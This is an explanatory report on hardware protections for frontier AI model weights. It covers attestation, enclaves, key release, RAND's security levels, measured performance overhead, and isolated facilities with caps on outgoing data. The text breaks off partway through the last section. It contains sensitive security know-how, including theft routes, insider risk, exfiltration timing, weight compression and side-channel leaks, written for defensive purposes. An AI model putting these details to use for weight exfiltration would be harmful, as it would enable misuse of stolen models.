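# Hardware attestation and destructive fail-safes for protecting AI model weights

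## What has to be protected, and the hardware meant to protect it

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model. A developer produces them by training the model on vast amounts of text and other data, and anyone with a copy can run the model. This makes the weights of the most capable systems, known as frontier models, an obvious target for theft. Some engineers and policy researchers want computer hardware to help protect them, using two kinds of mechanism. Attestation requires a machine to prove what software it has loaded before it receives the weights. A destructive fail-safe irreversibly erases data or disables hardware when it detects an anomaly, such as somebody opening the case.

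### What a thief gets

Most later discussion starts from *Securing AI Model Weights*, in which RAND (2024), a US policy research organization, compared the cost of training a model with the cost of running it. It cited estimates of $78 million to train OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that language models process. These prices are dated, but the gap explains why someone would steal weights, since a thief avoids the cost of training. The thief still needs some computing power and the model's architecture, which RAND thought an attacker might infer from the structure of the weights.

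Sella Nevo, who led the RAND study, described the consequences in an interview, *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). A developer can watch for abuse of a model it offers over the internet, but not of a copy on somebody else's machines. It also cannot count on the refusals it trained into the model, because the new holder can remove them with a little further training (fine-tuning).

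The owner cannot recall a stolen copy of the weights. The copy works as well as the original without any contact with the owner, and the thief can copy it again. RAND knew of one leak of a leading model, and perhaps a second. It cited press reports on a Meta language model in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in early 2024.

Models go out of date, and Nevo granted that this limits the damage from theft where the worry is economic competition between countries, though even there a theft might be worth years of progress. But someone who wants to do something terrible with a dangerous model could still use it after the developer releases a better one a few months later.

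### Why weights are harder to protect than a key

Computer security already has good ways of protecting small secrets. A cryptographic key is a secret number used to encrypt and decrypt data, and a common length is 256 bits, or 32 bytes. A model with one trillion parameters (the individual weights) stored at 8 bits each takes up one terabyte (10¹² bytes), roughly 31 billion times the size of the key.

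The size of the weights helps the defender in one way, by making them slow to steal. Over a connection limited to one megabyte per second, the key gets out in 32 millionths of a second, while the weights take more than eleven days. This is why RAND is interested in hardware that limits how fast data can leave. The experts it interviewed disagreed about the idea. Some thought it was incredibly useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought it was ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use.

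A cryptographic key is in most ways easier to protect than model weights. It can stay inside one small hardened device, which uses it internally and outputs only the results. Weights have to be loaded into the processor that runs the model, which works through billions of them to produce a single word and, on ordinary commercial hardware, needs them decrypted. *Hardware-Enabled Security*, a draft from the US standards agency NIST (Bartock, Souppaya and Knoll, 2026), describes the usual practice in cloud computing, which is to encrypt data in storage and on the network, then decrypt it for processing.

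The weights are also stored in many places. A one-terabyte model usually spans several accelerators, the specialized chips that run AI models, and a company with many customers runs many such groups at once. It also has backups and research copies. Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads the SL5 Task Force, an industry group on AI security, said in a talk (Thiergart (2025), *Security*) that some weights were still on researchers' own laptops, though she expected companies to reduce this. RAND lists "additional (less secure) copies" as a separate route of attack, which a company's defenses on its main servers may not block.

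Erasing a key therefore protects only weights that are still encrypted. Suppose a company stores a terabyte of weights encrypted under one 32-byte key. Destroying every copy of that key takes a fraction of a second and makes the data on the disk useless, even to someone who steals the disk. But the decrypted weights in an accelerator's memory remain until something overwrites them or the power goes off, and an intruder who has already taken a decrypted copy elsewhere can still use it.

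### Theft, unauthorized launch, and who attempts them

Theft means taking a copy of the weights. An unauthorized launch means running a model on hardware, or for a purpose, that its owner has not approved, and it can happen without any theft. In April 2026, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay on the security of frontier companies, a group of unauthorized users reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model through access the company had given a contractor. They did not need a copy of the weights, and a lock on the weights would not have stopped them, because the right servers were running the right software.

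Attackers start with different kinds of access. A remote attacker gets in over a network, using a software flaw or a stolen password. An insider already has permission to do some of what a theft requires. An attacker with physical access to the machine may be a burglar, a technician or the operator of a rented data center. RAND sorted 38 attack routes into nine categories, and the physical ones range from planting a small device to armed break-in and military takeover.

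These types overlap. A remote attacker with an employee's password looks like an insider. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that gives its owner full remote control of the computer it is plugged into, so someone with brief physical access can gain remote access that lasts for months.

Nevo illustrated the risk from insiders with a company where 50 employees can read the weights in full and the chief executive is 98 percent sure that each one won't leak them. If their temptations are independent, the chance that none of them leaks is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36 percent. The 98 percent figure is only an illustration, since Nevo thinks no chief executive has 50 employees that trustworthy, and independence is a strong assumption. Still, the risk generally grows with the number of people who have access, which explains why RAND wanted to reduce that number. It also wanted to limit the remaining staff to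 working with the model through an interface that makes copying difficult. RAND's experts broadly agreed that insiders were a significant risk, but agreed much less about physical attacks and other routes outside ordinary cybersecurity.

Physical attackers are important for what follows because makers of AI chips tend to leave them out. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for the highest level of protection, notes that commercial threat models, which list the attacks a product is supposed to withstand, exclude physical ones.

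### One server starting up

Suppose a company has installed a server in a rented data center, with the weights encrypted on its disk. The description below follows the protective hardware in the order it acts, starting when a technician turns the server on.

When the processor starts, it first runs a small program that the manufacturer fixed in the chip along with a key or the fingerprint of one. Together they form the root of trust, on which every later security check depends. Because the root of trust comes first, nothing else on the machine can check it.

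That small program reads the next piece of software from storage and checks that it has a valid digital signature, which only the holder of an approved signing key could have made. If the signature is valid, the software runs and checks the piece after it, and so on up to the operating system. If a signature is invalid, the process halts. This process, called secure boot, establishes that an approved party signed the software, but not that the software is safe. An old version with a known flaw still has a valid signature until someone revokes it.

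Measured boot runs alongside and blocks nothing. It computes a fingerprint, or hash, of each piece of software before that piece runs, and folds it into a protected register, a small store that ordinary software cannot simply overwrite. The rule is

new register value = H(old register value, H(software)),

where H is a hash function: a calculation that gives a short result, changes completely if the input changes at all, and is infeasible to run backward. The final value thus depends on every piece of software and on the order in which they loaded. A malicious program that loads halfway through cannot choose a later input that brings the register back to the value an honest start would have produced.

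Attestation lets the company check this evidence from outside the server. The company's own computer sends the server a fresh random number. The server's hardware signs that number and the register values with a private key held in the chip, and a certificate from the manufacturer shows that the key belongs to a genuine device. The company checks the signature and compares the values with the ones it expects. The random number stops an attacker from replaying a report recorded before the server was compromised. If everything matches, a key service sends the server the key that decrypts the weights, a step known as key release.

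The server now has the key and will soon hold decrypted weights in a building that someone else owns. An enclave, or trusted execution environment, is a protected area of the processor whose contents the operating system and the machine's operator should not be able to read. Running software inside enclaves is called confidential computing. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory and blocks other programs from accessing it. Bartock and colleagues built a prototype in which an encrypted AI model analyzes sample health data inside an enclave. They limit their claim of protection against privileged software to cases "when the platform is patched" and attestation has verified its configuration.

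Accelerators do most of the computation, but Thiergart and colleagues observe that Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on an enclave in the server's main processor for memory isolation and for checking code. They want accelerators that can shut out the rest of the server on their own. They also ask for tamper protection around the accelerator's cores and memory, because data there is unencrypted during computation.

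The key service usually keeps its own master key in a hardware security module (HSM), a hardened device that stores and uses keys without revealing them. Other machines send it data to decrypt or sign, and it returns the result. Independent laboratories certify HSMs at several security levels. HSMs are built for small secrets and small calculations, so they aren't suited to holding a whole model and returning only its answers, which would keep the weights inside the device. RAND recommended developing HSM-like devices with an interface specialized for machine learning.

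Finally, the technician might open the enclosure. A tamper-evident enclosure shows afterwards that somebody opened it, for example through a broken seal. A tamper-responsive one acts at once, typically by zeroization, which means erasing keys or other secrets so that nobody can recover them from the device. Zeroization on an alarm is one kind of destructive fail-safe, and permanently disabling the chip is another. A reversible lockout instead stops use after an anomaly but lets authorized people restore it. This difference matters if the technician was only replacing a fan, because a destructive fail-safe could still erase the keys or disable the chip.

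### RAND's five levels, and where the laboratories stand

How much of this protection a company needs depends on which attackers it wants to keep out. RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies for its May 2024 report. The most influential part of the report is a scale of five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each corresponding to a class of attacker. A later RAND study, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), reprints the definitions.

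| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rough upper limit of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, including hobbyist hackers | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic or moderate efforts | One capable person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, $1 million; insiders have less money but real access |
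| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 specialists, one year, $10 million, with state resources |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists years ahead of public knowledge, several years, $1 billion |

The definitions are worded more cautiously at the higher levels. An SL3 system "can likely thwart" its attackers, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" of its attackers. RAND said that SL5 was not achievable at the time and would probably require help from the national security community. Its experts disagreed most about these upper levels. Some believed the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others believed no system could seriously hinder the strongest states.

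RAND's higher security levels rely more on hardware. SL1 already includes a root of trust, since modern computers come with one. SL4 adds confidential computing, because at that level RAND no longer trusts software assurances or general-purpose hardware at the critical points. The experts overwhelmingly favored confidential computing as the next step for protecting weights, although RAND judged it not ready for production in mid-2024. At SL5, all weights except those in production use are kept on a network with no outside connection. RAND also asks for independent layers of security, two at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, so even supporters of confidential computing did not expect an enclave to stop a state attacker by itself.

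Public estimates of the leading laboratories' security have risen gradually since then. In May 2025 Thiergart gave her personal impression that most were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, a few were trying SL4 measures, and some were far behind. Another outside assessment, *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, guessed that OpenAI was slightly above SL2, found Google DeepMind's claim to have reached SL2 credible, and did not believe xAI's claim that it could stop a motivated attacker who lacked state backing. By mid-2026 *Closing the AI Security Gap* called the frontier companies "broadly equivalent" to SL3. It credited Anthropic with some steps toward SL4, such as letting only approved programs run and limiting outgoing data, though Anthropic enforced that limit through the network and SL4 requires hardware enforcement.

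The newest estimate is slightly lower. In December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that security assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at or below SL3, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026). Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies, told the newspaper that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Anthropic objected that RAND had assessed it without access to its internal systems, according to a fuller account in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026).

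The objection is partly fair, since an outsider can easily miss a control that a company keeps quiet about. But Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 excluded sophisticated insiders from the scope of its safeguards, along with states using new chains of zero-days (flaws not yet known to the software's maker). The report added that no frontier developer did better. SL3 covers insiders, so by excluding the sophisticated ones, Anthropic seems to concede at least part of Rosen's point. Nobody in the dispute places either company at SL4, the first level aimed at states.

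There are four positions on what hardware should do about that gap. Supporters of attested release would keep the weights encrypted everywhere except inside machines that have proved what software they loaded. Supporters of isolated facilities, the approach of the SL5 draft standard, would rely on guarded buildings, disconnected networks and strict limits on outgoing data before relying on chip attestation. Supporters of destruction on tampering want devices to erase their keys or destroy themselves before an intruder can extract anything. Supporters of reversible lockouts would have the hardware stop and wait for authorized people to restore it, because they expect many alarms to be false.

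## The case for releasing weights only to attested hardware

Supporters of attested release assume that weights will be in many places. A company can guard a few machines very closely, but not every storage bucket, backup disk and network cable. If it encrypts the weights in all those places, and only approved machines running approved software can obtain the key, someone who copies the file can't use it. The company can then put most of its effort into protecting the enclaves that decrypt the weights and the service that holds the key.

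The most detailed version of this argument is *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper by Pattern Labs (an AI security company since renamed Irregular) and Anthropic. It covers inference, which means running a finished model to answer requests. The two companies assume an attacker who controls everything outside the enclave, including the server's operating system, the network and the storage that holds the encrypted weights. That much control would defeat the defenses of most corporate networks. Their stated goal is still modest. Borrowing an industry consortium's wording, they aim to make an attack by the platform's operator no longer "economically or logically viable", which falls short of making it impossible. Irregular was similarly modest when it announced the paper, presenting confidential computing as one part of a larger security system.

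Attested release also lets a developer send a model to a site it does not control. Some banks and governments cannot send their data to an outside cloud, so they want to run the model on their own premises. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) explains that once weights leave the developer's data center, the developer has a contract with the customer but no technical way to enforce it. A key that works only under agreed conditions would provide one.

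Companies also have a commercial reason to use attested hardware, because customers pay for privacy. *private ai clouds are the future of inference*, a late-2025 post on the forum LessWrong, describes services that hide users' questions even from the company running the model. If the weights are readable only inside the same protected boundary, a thief has to break the protection that already guards the questions. A company might therefore install hardware for its customers that it would never have bought just to stop a foreign intelligence service.

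Specialists seem to find the overall case persuasive. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and research what would do most for AI security. Confidential computing ranked fourth in importance, and a national strategy for deterring theft and sabotage ranked first. Three of the paper's writers work for Irregular, which sells security services to AI laboratories and helped design the interviews, although the experts supplied the ranking.

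### From encrypted file to running model

Suppose again that a company wants to run a terabyte of weights on a server in a rented data center. It first encrypts the weights with a data key, then usually encrypts that key with a master key that stays in the key service. The company can then store the encrypted weights and the encrypted data key together in ordinary cloud storage.

A stolen encrypted file is useless only if no readable copy survives elsewhere and the encryption lasts. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that a thief can keep the file for years and wait for someone to break the cipher or the key service. A smaller risk is that ciphers have limits on how much data one key can safely encrypt, and a company that encrypts many large models under one key may exceed them.

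The server then starts the program that will run the model inside an enclave, and the hardware records fingerprints of that program and of the software underneath it. The company must trust the hardware to measure correctly and must know in advance which fingerprints to expect. In the prototype that Bartock and colleagues built, the measurements describe the machine's initial state, so an attacker who later takes over the program through a bug may leave them unchanged. Microsoft's *How to secure edge AI in customer-owned environments* (2026) therefore advises treating key release as a lease that expires unless the machine keeps supplying fresh evidence that it is still in the approved state.

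Next the hardware signs two reports, because the processor and the accelerator are separate devices and checking the processor doesn't show whether the accelerator is genuine. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes servers on which Intel's enclave technology, TDX, signs a report on the software in the enclave, and the NVIDIA accelerator signs one on itself. Both reports are trustworthy only if the signing keys stay secret. Pogorelec notes that a valid signature looks the same whether the key is still in the chip or an attacker has extracted it, and researchers have documented physical attacks on these chips.

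A verifier now compares the reports with the expected values. Bartock and colleagues use an Intel service as the verifier, which checks the processor's report and returns a signed token. The server passes the token to a second program, the key broker, which compares it with the release policy and then requests the key from a separate key management system. That system applies its own policy, so the key is released only if both policies allow it. These roles are only partly separate, because in this prototype Intel makes the processor, runs the service that checks its report and supplies the key broker.

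The verifier also needs an up-to-date list of revoked hardware and software, and someone must have correctly judged the approved software to be safe. For example, approved software may include a function for exporting data. Imran Siddique of OPAQUE, a confidential computing company, writes in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure* that "an attested application with an approved export function still has that function."

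If the values match, the key service releases the data key in a form that only this enclave can read. The enclave has already generated a temporary key pair and put the public key in its signed report. The service encrypts the data key with that public key, and decrypting it requires the matching private key, which never leaves the enclave. An attacker who forwards a genuine server's report to get the data key therefore can't decrypt what the service returns. This step depends on the key service refusing everyone else, and so on the people who can edit its policy.

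The enclave can now decrypt the weights. Homomorphic encryption allows computation on data that is still encrypted, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged it too immature for models of this size. In NVIDIA's design, the enclave in the main processor handles the weights first. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* explains that this enclave encrypts the weights before sending them to the accelerator, which decrypts them into a region of its memory that hardware firewalls isolate from the rest of the server.

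NVIDIA's protection therefore relies on an enclave designed by another company, usually Intel or AMD. If the processor's enclave fails, an attacker can read the weights before they reach the accelerator. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe an alternative in which the accelerator obtains the key by presenting its own attestation report, and the processor only forwards encrypted data it cannot read. The security of the weights then depends on the accelerator's enclave alone. The SL5 draft standard includes a similar request to chip makers.

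### The Anthropic and Irregular design

In the white paper, Pattern Labs and Anthropic first recommend that the program inside the enclave be a plain loader that contains no secrets. The loader fetches the encrypted weights, decrypts them, runs the model and does nothing else with them. It can communicate outside the enclave only through one predefined channel. Because the loader isn't tied to a particular model, the developer can reuse it for many models and rarely has to approve a new fingerprint. The developer can also show the loader's source code to the cloud provider and customers, who have their own reasons for checking it.

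A developer who has read the source code still cannot be sure what the finished program does, because whoever compiles it could add something. A cloud provider, for example, could add a function that copies out the weights. One of the paper's remedies is a reproducible build, a process that always turns the same source into exactly the same file, so each party can build the program separately and compare the results. The computers that build the loader still need strong protection, because malicious code planted there would enter the enclave with everyone's approval.

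Choosing where to run the key service is harder. The cloud provider's service is the most convenient option and may already support checking enclave reports. But an attacker who takes over the developer's administrator account could edit the release policy and decrypt the weights without any enclave. A developer that runs a key service on its own machine avoids this risk but must build the service securely and write the code that checks the reports.

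The key service can also run inside the enclave, so that the key is created there and never leaves. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, this is effectively necessary to meet RAND's requirements for SL4 and SL5. It is awkward in practice because some enclaves have no permanent storage. A key held only in memory is lost when the power fails, and any backup is another copy to protect.

Two further recommendations are for the developer to keep the key service for especially risky models offline until an approved server needs it, and to withdraw approval from old versions of the loader. Without the second step, an attacker could start a retired version with a known flaw and receive the key in the normal way.

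RAND's conditions for SL4 and SL5 also include enclaves that resist physical attack, which vendors of commercial enclaves do not promise. A company that followed the white paper exactly, using hardware it can buy today, would therefore probably still fall short of SL4.

The design also covers only inference, not training, fine-tuning, research on a model's internals or backups, although Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that an insecure backup may defeat the whole arrangement. This exclusion is large because weights come out of training in readable form unless the training took place in an enclave, and researchers keep working with them afterwards. The paper sketches two ways to protect weights before they are encrypted. The developer can harden its training servers and destroy the readable copy once it has an encrypted one, or it can train inside an enclave from the start.

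Pattern Labs and Anthropic also left out the connections between accelerators, which matter because a large model needs several. Asad and Grunseid describe newer Blackwell servers that encrypt the traffic between accelerators.

### What the protection costs in speed

One practical worry about confidential computing is that it may slow servers down. Asad and Grunseid point out that if the protection halved a server's output, most operators would do without it. They measured the slowdown on one server with Intel Xeon processors and eight NVIDIA B200 (Blackwell) accelerators. They ran each workload twice on the same machine with the same disks, once with confidential computing on and once with it off.

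| Workload | Accelerators | Output lost |
|---|---|---|
| Inference with the serving software as shipped, in its worst mode | 1 | 35–39% |
| Inference with patched and tuned software | 1 | under 1% |
| Inference on MiniMax-M2.7 (229 billion parameters), mostly generating text | 4 | about 1.5% |
| The same model | 8 | about 3% |
| Training, with models of about 41 and 43 billion parameters | 8 | 10–13% |

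With protection on, the accelerators do arithmetic as fast as before, but communication is slower because the processor sends them every command through an encrypted channel. Sending one command took 15.7 microseconds, compared with 3.45 with protection off.

Asad and Grunseid wrote a small test program that imitates a language model and issues about 181 commands at each step. When the processor sent the commands one by one, encryption lengthened each step from 2.6 to 6.4 milliseconds. When the program recorded the whole sequence in advance and sent it as a single command, the slowdown fell to 4 percent. They conclude that software causes most of the 30 to 40 percent losses and that operators can avoid them.

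This seems right for the software, which an operator can tune, but they also count long prompts with short answers as avoidable. An operator can't easily stop customers from submitting a hundred-page contract and asking for a yes or no.

Traffic between accelerators adds overhead that tuning only partly removes, and it accounts for all of the overhead in training. A developer that trained inside enclaves to close the white paper's gap would therefore face a relative overhead several times higher than for inference.

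For a company that needs 1,000 unprotected accelerators to serve its customers, a 3 percent loss means buying about 31 more, and a 35 percent loss means about 540 more. Loading the model also takes longer, because encrypted transfers run at roughly 10 gigabytes per second for each accelerator. At that rate, a terabyte spread evenly over eight accelerators would take about 13 seconds if all eight could load at full speed together, which is a minor delay for a server that then runs for days.

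These results come from a single server. The largest model Asad and Grunseid list has 397 billion parameters, while Pattern Labs and Anthropic put the largest models of 2025 at up to a few trillion. Asad and Grunseid did not measure the time that attestation and start-up take, or traffic between servers, which they expect to be harder to protect without a large slowdown. They also assumed that the enclaves were secure. Both work at Confidential.ai and presumably have an interest in reporting a small slowdown, though the paired design of their tests makes them easy for others to repeat. Speed no longer looks like a good reason to reject attested release for inference, at least for models that fit on one server.

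### What exists in 2026

Developers now have hardware, instructions and some products for trying attested release. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* lists support for confidential computing on three generations of accelerator (Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin) and includes model weights among the data it protects, including on customers' own premises.

NIST's draft guidance, published in May 2026, includes working instructions for the whole sequence. In its example, Bartock and colleagues run an encrypted model on a rented Microsoft virtual machine with an Intel processor, so they do not cover the harder problem of getting weights onto an accelerator. They also take shortcuts that they warn against in real use, such as keeping passwords in an unencrypted file. The example shows engineers how the parts fit together, but a system for frontier weights would need more work.

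In September 2026 OPAQUE released the Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard specifically for weights. Siddique told Pogorelec that most confidential AI protects the customer, whereas the Manifest "protects the model from the customer". The manifest is a file that identifies a set of weights and states the conditions for unlocking them, including the approved software fingerprints and the hardware evidence a server must supply. The model's builder and a custodian, who runs the key service, both sign it. If a server does not renew its permission on schedule, the permission expires and the server must stop answering requests and wipe its key.

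OPAQUE's public demonstration runs the key broker and the server's side of the exchange in one ordinary program on one computer, with made-up attestation evidence and a placeholder key, so it does not test any of this on real hardware. When Siddique tried it, the broker released the key for an approved fingerprint and refused it for a changed one. The standard's 91 public tests also passed, but they too use artificial certificates, and they skip the cryptographic check of the accelerator's report. Siddique acknowledges these limits and adds that a change of status in the program does not prove that the key is gone from memory.

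The demonstration provides good evidence that the decision logic works, but none about the hardware. OPAQUE reports that it has run the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 accelerator and on separate AMD and Intel servers in two commercial clouds. That would be the more relevant test, but Pogorelec's report of it relies on the company's own account.

Commercial products apply the same idea. Frontier Research's *Fortanix Makes Kubernetes AI Earn Its Keys. The Trust Perimeter Just Moved* (2026) describes a product from the security company Fortanix that requires attestation before decryption on Kubernetes, software many companies use to run programs across servers. Fortanix says the product is available now, but the networking company Cisco has validated it only as a public preview on a single machine, while a frontier service runs on many machines.

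Routine maintenance is another obstacle at that scale, because a software update changes the fingerprint. If nobody approves the new fingerprint in time, healthy servers lose access to the key. Spectro Cloud sells a service alongside Fortanix's that keeps accelerator servers in the state required to pass attestation.

Microsoft's guidance for customer-owned machines points out that a server with no outside connection cannot receive notice that the developer has revoked its permission. Microsoft recommends enforcing the rules locally and postponing risky operations when the hardware can't supply acceptable evidence. But the customers with the strictest data rules may be the ones who want a disconnected server. The developer then has to either grant them a long lease or accept that the model will stop working when a short one expires.

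### What the laboratories use for their own weights

There is less public evidence about frontier laboratories than about products. Anthropic put its name to the white paper with the most detailed design, but this is a reference design and does not describe the servers that run its Claude models.

The clearest sign of deployment came on December 2, 2026, when Amazon announced that customers can run Claude inside their own data centers for the first time (*AWS and Anthropic extend partnership to help even more organizations*, 2026). The customer supplies space and power, and Amazon installs and operates the machines. Wheatley's *AWS and Anthropic bring frontier AI to customers' on-premises environments* (2026) reports that the available models include Claude Opus, Sonnet and Haiku, with Claude Fable in a limited number of regions, and that the Turkish bank Akbank is an early adopter. Some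 of Anthropic's most valuable weights will therefore sit in buildings that neither Anthropic nor Amazon owns.

Amazon says it meets Anthropic's security requirements. It relies on Nitro v7, the newest version of its security hardware, which it says prevents its staff from accessing data on the accelerators. According to a Ukrainian news report, Сизов's *AWS вперше робить Anthropic Claude доступним локально* (2026), Amazon also says Nitro v7 is one reason Anthropic allowed it to offer Claude locally. If so, hardware isolation has already influenced a decision about where frontier weights may go.

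This does not show that Claude's weights are under attested key release, because Anthropic's requirements might rest on other controls. Amazon and Wheatley both explain the isolation mainly as protection for customers' data. Shutting out Amazon's own staff would also help protect the weights, but the customer, who controls the building, is a separate risk. Such promises are also hard for outsiders to check. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a 2023 review of the Nitro system by the security firm NCC Group, but it predates this version.

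OpenAI is moving in the same direction. Business Quarter's *AWS expands on-premises enterprise AI capabilities* (2026) reported on December 3 that OpenAI's models were also becoming available through Amazon's on-site machines. OpenAI's 2024 statement on secure infrastructure described protections the company wanted accelerators to have, so it is weak evidence of what the company runs now. The LessWrong post gave about 70 percent odds that both OpenAI and Anthropic would launch private AI clouds by mid-2027, but this is an outsider's forecast and not evidence that either company plans to do so.

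A smaller developer, the Canadian company Cohere, has gone further in public. *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026) reported in September that the company's hosted service now runs models under confidential computing. Cohere plans to publish the software that serves the models so that outside auditors can check it, much as the white paper recommends. But Cohere's *Security Model* states that the goal is to hide customers' prompts and answers from everyone else, including Cohere. The commercial argument for attested hardware is right at least that companies are selling privacy. Giving weights the same protection requires a further decision to encrypt them and tie their decryption key to the same attestation check.

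Google also offers a privacy service, Private AI Compute, which runs on Google's own accelerators, called TPUs, according to the LessWrong post. However, the newsletter writer elsiejang1 reported in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* that TPUs did not yet support confidential computing. Both accounts could be right if Google protects the service by isolating the machines around the chips.

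Chip variety is a problem for Anthropic too, because it runs its models on Amazon's and Google's accelerators as well as NVIDIA's. As elsiejang1 observes, weights are only as secure as the least secure chip or data center that runs them. A developer could release keys only to fully attested machines, but then it couldn't run its most valuable models on part of its hardware, at a time when computing power is scarce.

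## The case for relying first on isolated facilities

Supporters of isolated facilities prefer to keep the weights from spreading. They would store a few copies in a few guarded buildings, cut most outside connections and slow down the rest. They would still use attestation inside those buildings, but if it failed, an intruder would have to get a terabyte of data past the other defenses.

The most detailed plan of this kind is the SL5 Task Force's draft standard of March 2026. Thiergart and colleagues wrote it with input from laboratory security staff, data center operators and former government officials. They thank the head of security at OpenAI and the deputy head of security at Anthropic, among others, though this doesn't imply that either endorses the text. The draft covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips. It is meant to let a laboratory reach SL5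 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to.

The main intended user is a laboratory close to automating its own AI research. Thiergart and colleagues expect the value of frontier models to come increasingly from this internal work rather than from serving customers. Much of the case for isolation depends on this expectation. If it is correct, such a laboratory would lose far less by cutting a model off from the internet than would a company that sells access to millions of people.

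### A network inside a network

The outer layer of the design is a network with no connection to the internet or any other outside system. It can use encrypted links to connect several sites, including researchers' offices. Each link passes through two encryption devices from different manufacturers, so a flaw in one product doesn't expose the traffic.

The buildings follow rules that US intelligence agencies use for rooms holding their most sensitive secrets. They have unbroken walls, interlocking double doors, no wireless devices and shielding against radio emissions. At least two people with the highest clearance must be present at all times.

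This network contains smaller zones for the machines that handle weights. The draft calls them Weight Enclaves, which is confusing because "enclave" often means a protected area of a processor, while each of these is a group of machines in one building. Training, inference and research on a model's internals happen there. Only software that the laboratory has tested and signed may run, and nobody may write and run code interactively.

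Researchers and AI models doing research can still try out unreviewed code on confined machines in the outer network. An attacker who corrupts one of those experiments reaches a machine with no weights on it.

### The cap on outgoing data

Hardware at the edge of each weight zone limits how fast data can leave. An intruder who controls every computer inside still can't send data out any faster, even if nobody has noticed the attack. The time a theft takes is the size of the weights divided by the speed of the link. One terabyte is 8 × 10¹² bits, so at one megabit (10⁶ bits) per second the calculation is

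8 × 10¹² bits ÷ 10⁶ bits per second = 8 × 10⁶ seconds, or about 93 days.

This assumes that the thief has the whole link and that nobody else needs it. In practice the same link carries the model's answers, so a lower cap also limits legitimate use. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, count a token of uncompressed text as at most about 17 bits. At that size, the trade-off looks like this:

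| Limit on outgoing data | Time to send one terabyte | Text the link can carry |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 59 million tokens per second |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours | 5.9 million tokens per second |
| 10 megabits per second | 9.3 days | 590,000 tokens per second |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 59,000 tokens per second |
| 5 kilobits per second | 51 years | about 290 tokens per second |

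Thiergart and colleagues have not yet chosen a limit. They say that the cap depends on the weights being much larger than the outputs that have to leave, and that a laboratory for which this is false needs other controls. The assumption looks safe for a laboratory whose staff mostly want research results, but less so for a large commercial service. A company that sends its customers a million tokens a second needs about 17 megabits per second, and at that speed a terabyte can leave in less than six days.

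The laboratory can reduce the traffic by processing results inside the zone and sending only the final answer, without the model's reasoning text. It can also compress what it sends. Rinberg and colleagues, two of whom work at Anthropic, had a model rewrite its answers succinctly and then compressed the rewrites, reducing the text to roughly 3 percent of its original size. Lowering the cap in proportion would stretch those six days to several months, if customers accept rewritten answers.

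In their most extreme scheme, which sends only ten bits, a small model asks a large one ten yes-or-no questions about a problem and then revises its own answer. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, this fixed 23 percent of the answers that the small model had got wrong and the large one had got right. But the small model fixed 19 percent when it answered its own questions, so most of the gain on GSM8K came from reconsidering the problem, not from the ten bits. The ordinary compression results are better evidence that a tight cap is workable.

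According to *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026), a thief can also compress the weights themselves, so uploading them could take less than 93 days. The paper still counts upload limits among the most straightforward and effective defenses.

Anthropic already uses a looser version of the cap. *Activating ASL3 protections* describes "preliminary egress bandwidth controls", which can help security systems detect unusual outgoing traffic and block a theft. Introducing them had the added benefit of making Anthropic find out how data was leaving its systems. The company hopes eventually to set limits so low that stealing the weights before anyone notices would be very difficult. Its protections are aimed mainly at sophisticated attackers without state backing, a less demanding goal than SL5.

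A cap on outgoing data works only if data can't bypass it, for example through radio emissions or hidden equipment. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimates that added shielding, sensors and inspections could hold such leaks to a few kilobits per second. At five kilobits per second, even a fairly small model of 70 billion parameters would take more than three years to leak. The added equipment would cost less than 1 percent as much as the computers it protects.

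Those figures come from a three-week research sprint on a different problem, checking that a country is keeping to an AI treaty. The estimate may be too optimistic for theft, because a thief who already has the weights can still benefit after being caught, while a country that cheats on a treaty loses as soon as inspectors catch it.

A cap on data leaving by cable also doesn't stop someone from carrying weights out on a disk. Under the draft, large transfers between weight zones go by encrypted disk because the zones have no direct network connection, so the people who handle the disks must be trustworthy. Operations on weights require two people's approval, including at least one from the most heavily vetted group, but Thiergart and colleagues doubt that a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help.

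### What the draft still needs from accelerators

Inside the weight zone, the draft requires much of the hardware that supporters of attested release want. Each accelerator must prove its identity and which firmware it is running before it receives sensitive data, and accelerators must check one another before exchanging it. They must also encrypt traffic between chips, run only signed code and resist tampering, possibly by erasing sensitive data.

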